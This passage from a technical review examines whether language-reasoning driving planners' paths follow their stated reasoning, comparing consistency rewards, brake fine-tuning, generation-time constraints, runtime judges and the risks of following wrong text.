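The consistency scores probably overstate the improvement, because training rewarded the same kind of match they measure. The phrase-matching check that Yu and colleagues built from *Alpamayo-R1*'s description missed most of the real mismatches. *Alpamayo-R1* presents the discrete action tokens as the part of the model that reinforcement learning can directly adjust, but the car follows a path from the separate action expert. Improvements in the tokens might not fully carry over to that path, which could help explain why Alpamayo 1.5 didn't clearly beat R1 on agreement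 in VLADriveBench.

### Checking every step from image to path

Foutter and colleagues argue that matching the final decision to the path is too weak a requirement, since the decision may itself rest on a false description. Their planner writes a scene description, a justification and a maneuver before the path. A separate model, the critic, checks five connections:

1. Does the description fit the image?
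2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the maneuver follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the maneuver?
5. Does the path also fit the justification?

For each connection, the critic estimates a probability *c* that the two parts are consistent. The reward adds up the logarithms, Σ ln *c*, so one bad connection lowers the total sharply. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72. The full reward also includes terms for path accuracy and text format.

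The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All versions started from the same supervised model, and the last three columns give the percentage judged consistent.

| Reward | Path error (ADE) | Description fits image | Path fits justification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 48.0 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 51.7 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Match to expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 76.9 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
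| Five checks | 4.32 m | 69.2 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

The paper's stated improvements of 4 and 18 percent are percentage points, measured against the two rewards in the middle rows. Path accuracy falls slightly. Foutter and colleagues put the drop at about 5 percent, but their tables show 3.7 percent in Germany and 3.0 percent on a similar test in the United States.

The five checks worked best for connecting the reasoning to the path, but the simpler reward for matching expert reasoning did better at keeping the description true to the image. This is consistent with the critic's lower accuracy on the first two checks (81 and 78 percent) than on the others (88 to 94 percent). Even with the five checks, the description did not match the image in almost a third of cases.

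Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the examples used to train the critic and also evaluated the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. On 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the check. The labels are therefore useful, but Gemini's evaluation is not independent evidence that the training worked.

Passing all five checks also doesn't prove that the path depends on the text, as the team acknowledges. One of its comparison models received a reward based on swapping in other reasoning, similar to a text replacement test. It scored 43.9 percent overall, about the same as the model rewarded for path accuracy alone. The evaluation measured only consistency, so it could have missed an increase in the text's influence on the path.

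### Teaching the planner to brake

A planner may fail to brake hard because hard braking is rare in its training data. Careful drivers slow down early, and ordinary recordings contain few sudden obstacles. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly fine-tuned ReCogDrive on real scenes with inserted obstacles. They changed only its action head, the part that turns the language model's internal state into a path.

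Such scenes need new target paths, because the recorded car drove straight through the place where the obstacle now stands. A simple target is constant braking that stops the car a distance *m* before an obstacle *d* meters ahead:

*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − *m*)), with positions *x*(*t*) = *vt* − ½*at*² until the car stops.

At 40 km/h, with an obstacle 22.2 meters ahead, the target path brakes at 3.1 m/s² and stops after 3.6 seconds, 2 meters short of the obstacle. If every training scene required a stop, the action head could do well by always braking. The training data also needs harmless scenes where the right target is to drive on, such as one with a pedestrian standing well to the side of the path.

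After the extra training, ReCogDrive braked much harder for the inserted obstacles. In one example, it stopped in front of a standing pedestrian, while all six models in their original form planned paths through the pedestrian. Theodoridis and colleagues report that the behavior carried over to objects absent from the training scenes and to unedited real scenes, with almost no decline in ordinary driving performance.

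The result also suggests that the original fault was in the action head. The language model stayed the same, so its internal state must already have contained enough information about the obstacle, but the action head had not learned to use it. This evidence comes from one model that receives a single camera image, and other models may lose the information earlier.

This remedy teaches the planner to react to what the network detects in the image, whether or not the text mentions it, so it doesn't make the path follow the reasoning trace. A planner can also score well in ordinary driving while stopping needlessly, so a tester should count needless stops separately. In *Failure-Driven Data Flywheel*, such stops increased when AutoVLA was trained to avoid more collisions. The order of training may matter too. ReCogDrive's reactions had weakened during earlier training for a higher NAVSIM score,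 and resuming that training could weaken them again.

### Constraining the path during generation

Cercola and colleagues adjusted Alpamayo 1.5's path as the model generated it, without retraining the model. They had found that the distance the model planned to travel hardly depended on how far away the obstacle was. Because the action expert builds its path in several steps, a developer can push each step toward a path that ends before the obstacle.

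In CARLA scenes with a blocked lane, such a constraint cut the share of plans that entered the obstacle's area from 58.1 to 14.5 percent. Guiding the planner toward a stop also prevented every collision in the 24 scenes reconstructed from real drives, but with so few scenes, the true collision rate could still be as high as 12 percent.

The constraint needs the obstacle's exact position, which the researchers supplied in the reconstructed scenes. A real car would have to rely on a detector. If the detector places an obstacle 3 meters too far away and the planner aims to stop 2 meters short of the reported position, the car in the 40 km/h example would reach the real obstacle at about 8 km/h. If the detector reports an obstacle that doesn't exist, the constraint will stop the car unnecessarily.

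The system could, for example, apply the constraint only when the reasoning trace calls for a stop and the detector finds an obstacle in the lane. This would avoid some false stops, but the constraint would not protect the car whenever the trace omitted the obstacle.

### Checking each plan before the car follows it

The consistency check in *Drive the Thoughts* could serve as a last safeguard. The best judge model that Yu and colleagues tested detected 81 percent of mismatches and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of matching pairs.

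At these rates, most of the judge's alarms would be false if mismatches are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 plans contain a mismatch. The judge would catch about 16 of them but also flag about 53 sound plans, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false. At ten plans per second, the 5.4 percent false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but delay the response to a real mismatch.

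A false alarm does little harm if the response is mild, such as asking the planner for another path. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s timing tests, generating a path took about 9 milliseconds once the reasoning was complete. The judge would also have to be fast, but the best one was Claude Opus 5.5, a large general-purpose model. A second path might repeat the mistake. The judge's misses matter most when the hazard is close, because the next plan may come too late to correct the mistake.

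Yu and colleagues tested their judges only on traces that people had already found to be sound. On the road, some traces will be false. An alarm means only that the text and path disagree, so the system still has to decide which one to follow.

### When the text is wrong

Every method that makes the path follow the text more closely also makes it follow the text's errors. In a simplified model, suppose a share *c* of plans follows the text and the rest depend only on the image. If the text is wrong in a share *p* of cases and the image-based plan in a share *q*, the share of wrong plans is

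*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

Raising *c* helps only if the text is wrong less often than the image-based plan.

Forcing MindDrive's path to match its text would have done harm. On recorded scenes, the model's stated speed decision and its path disagreed in 66.4 percent of frames. *Commit2Drive* reports that the text was wrong in 71 percent of these conflicts and the path in 13 percent. These figures must cover only the conflicts in which one of the two was wrong, because two conflicting decisions can't both match the expert driver's. In the remaining 16 percent, both were wrong. Matching the path to the text would therefore have made a correct speed decision wrong in 47 percent of all frames and corrected a wrong one in 9 percent.

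For inserted pedestrians, Alpamayo's text usually called for slowing or stopping, but most of its paths were unsafe. Following the text more closely would probably have prevented collisions. It would have helped less with inserted cars, because the text often called only for keeping a distance.

GRAVA shows how much harm a strong connection between reasoning and action can do. The replacement test that raised its score from 0.438 to 0.823 also implies that poor reasoning can lower the score by the same amount. The false "road clear" text that made Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians in CARLA had the same kind of influence on its driving.

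*Commit2Drive* limits this risk by filtering the decisions before the planner receives one. The filter uses the model's object detectors to rule out decisions such as accelerating toward a red light, so it won't help if the detectors miss the light. Separate rules for red lights and imminent collisions can also replace the language model's decision. In a test on ten routes, adding these rules didn't improve the driving score, which went from 53.09 to 51.57, a difference small enough to be chance.

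Another option is for the car to brake if either the text or the image-based plan calls for it, which reduces missed hazards but increases needless braking. Suppose the text misses 20 percent of hazards and the image-based plan misses 60 percent. If their errors were independent, both would miss a hazard in 12 percent of cases. They depend on the same images and would often fail together, so the real figure would probably be between 12 and 20 percent. If the text describes a nonexistent hazard in 2 percent of ordinary scenes and the image-based plan brakes needlessly in 1 percent, the car would brake needlessly in 2 to 3 percent of them.
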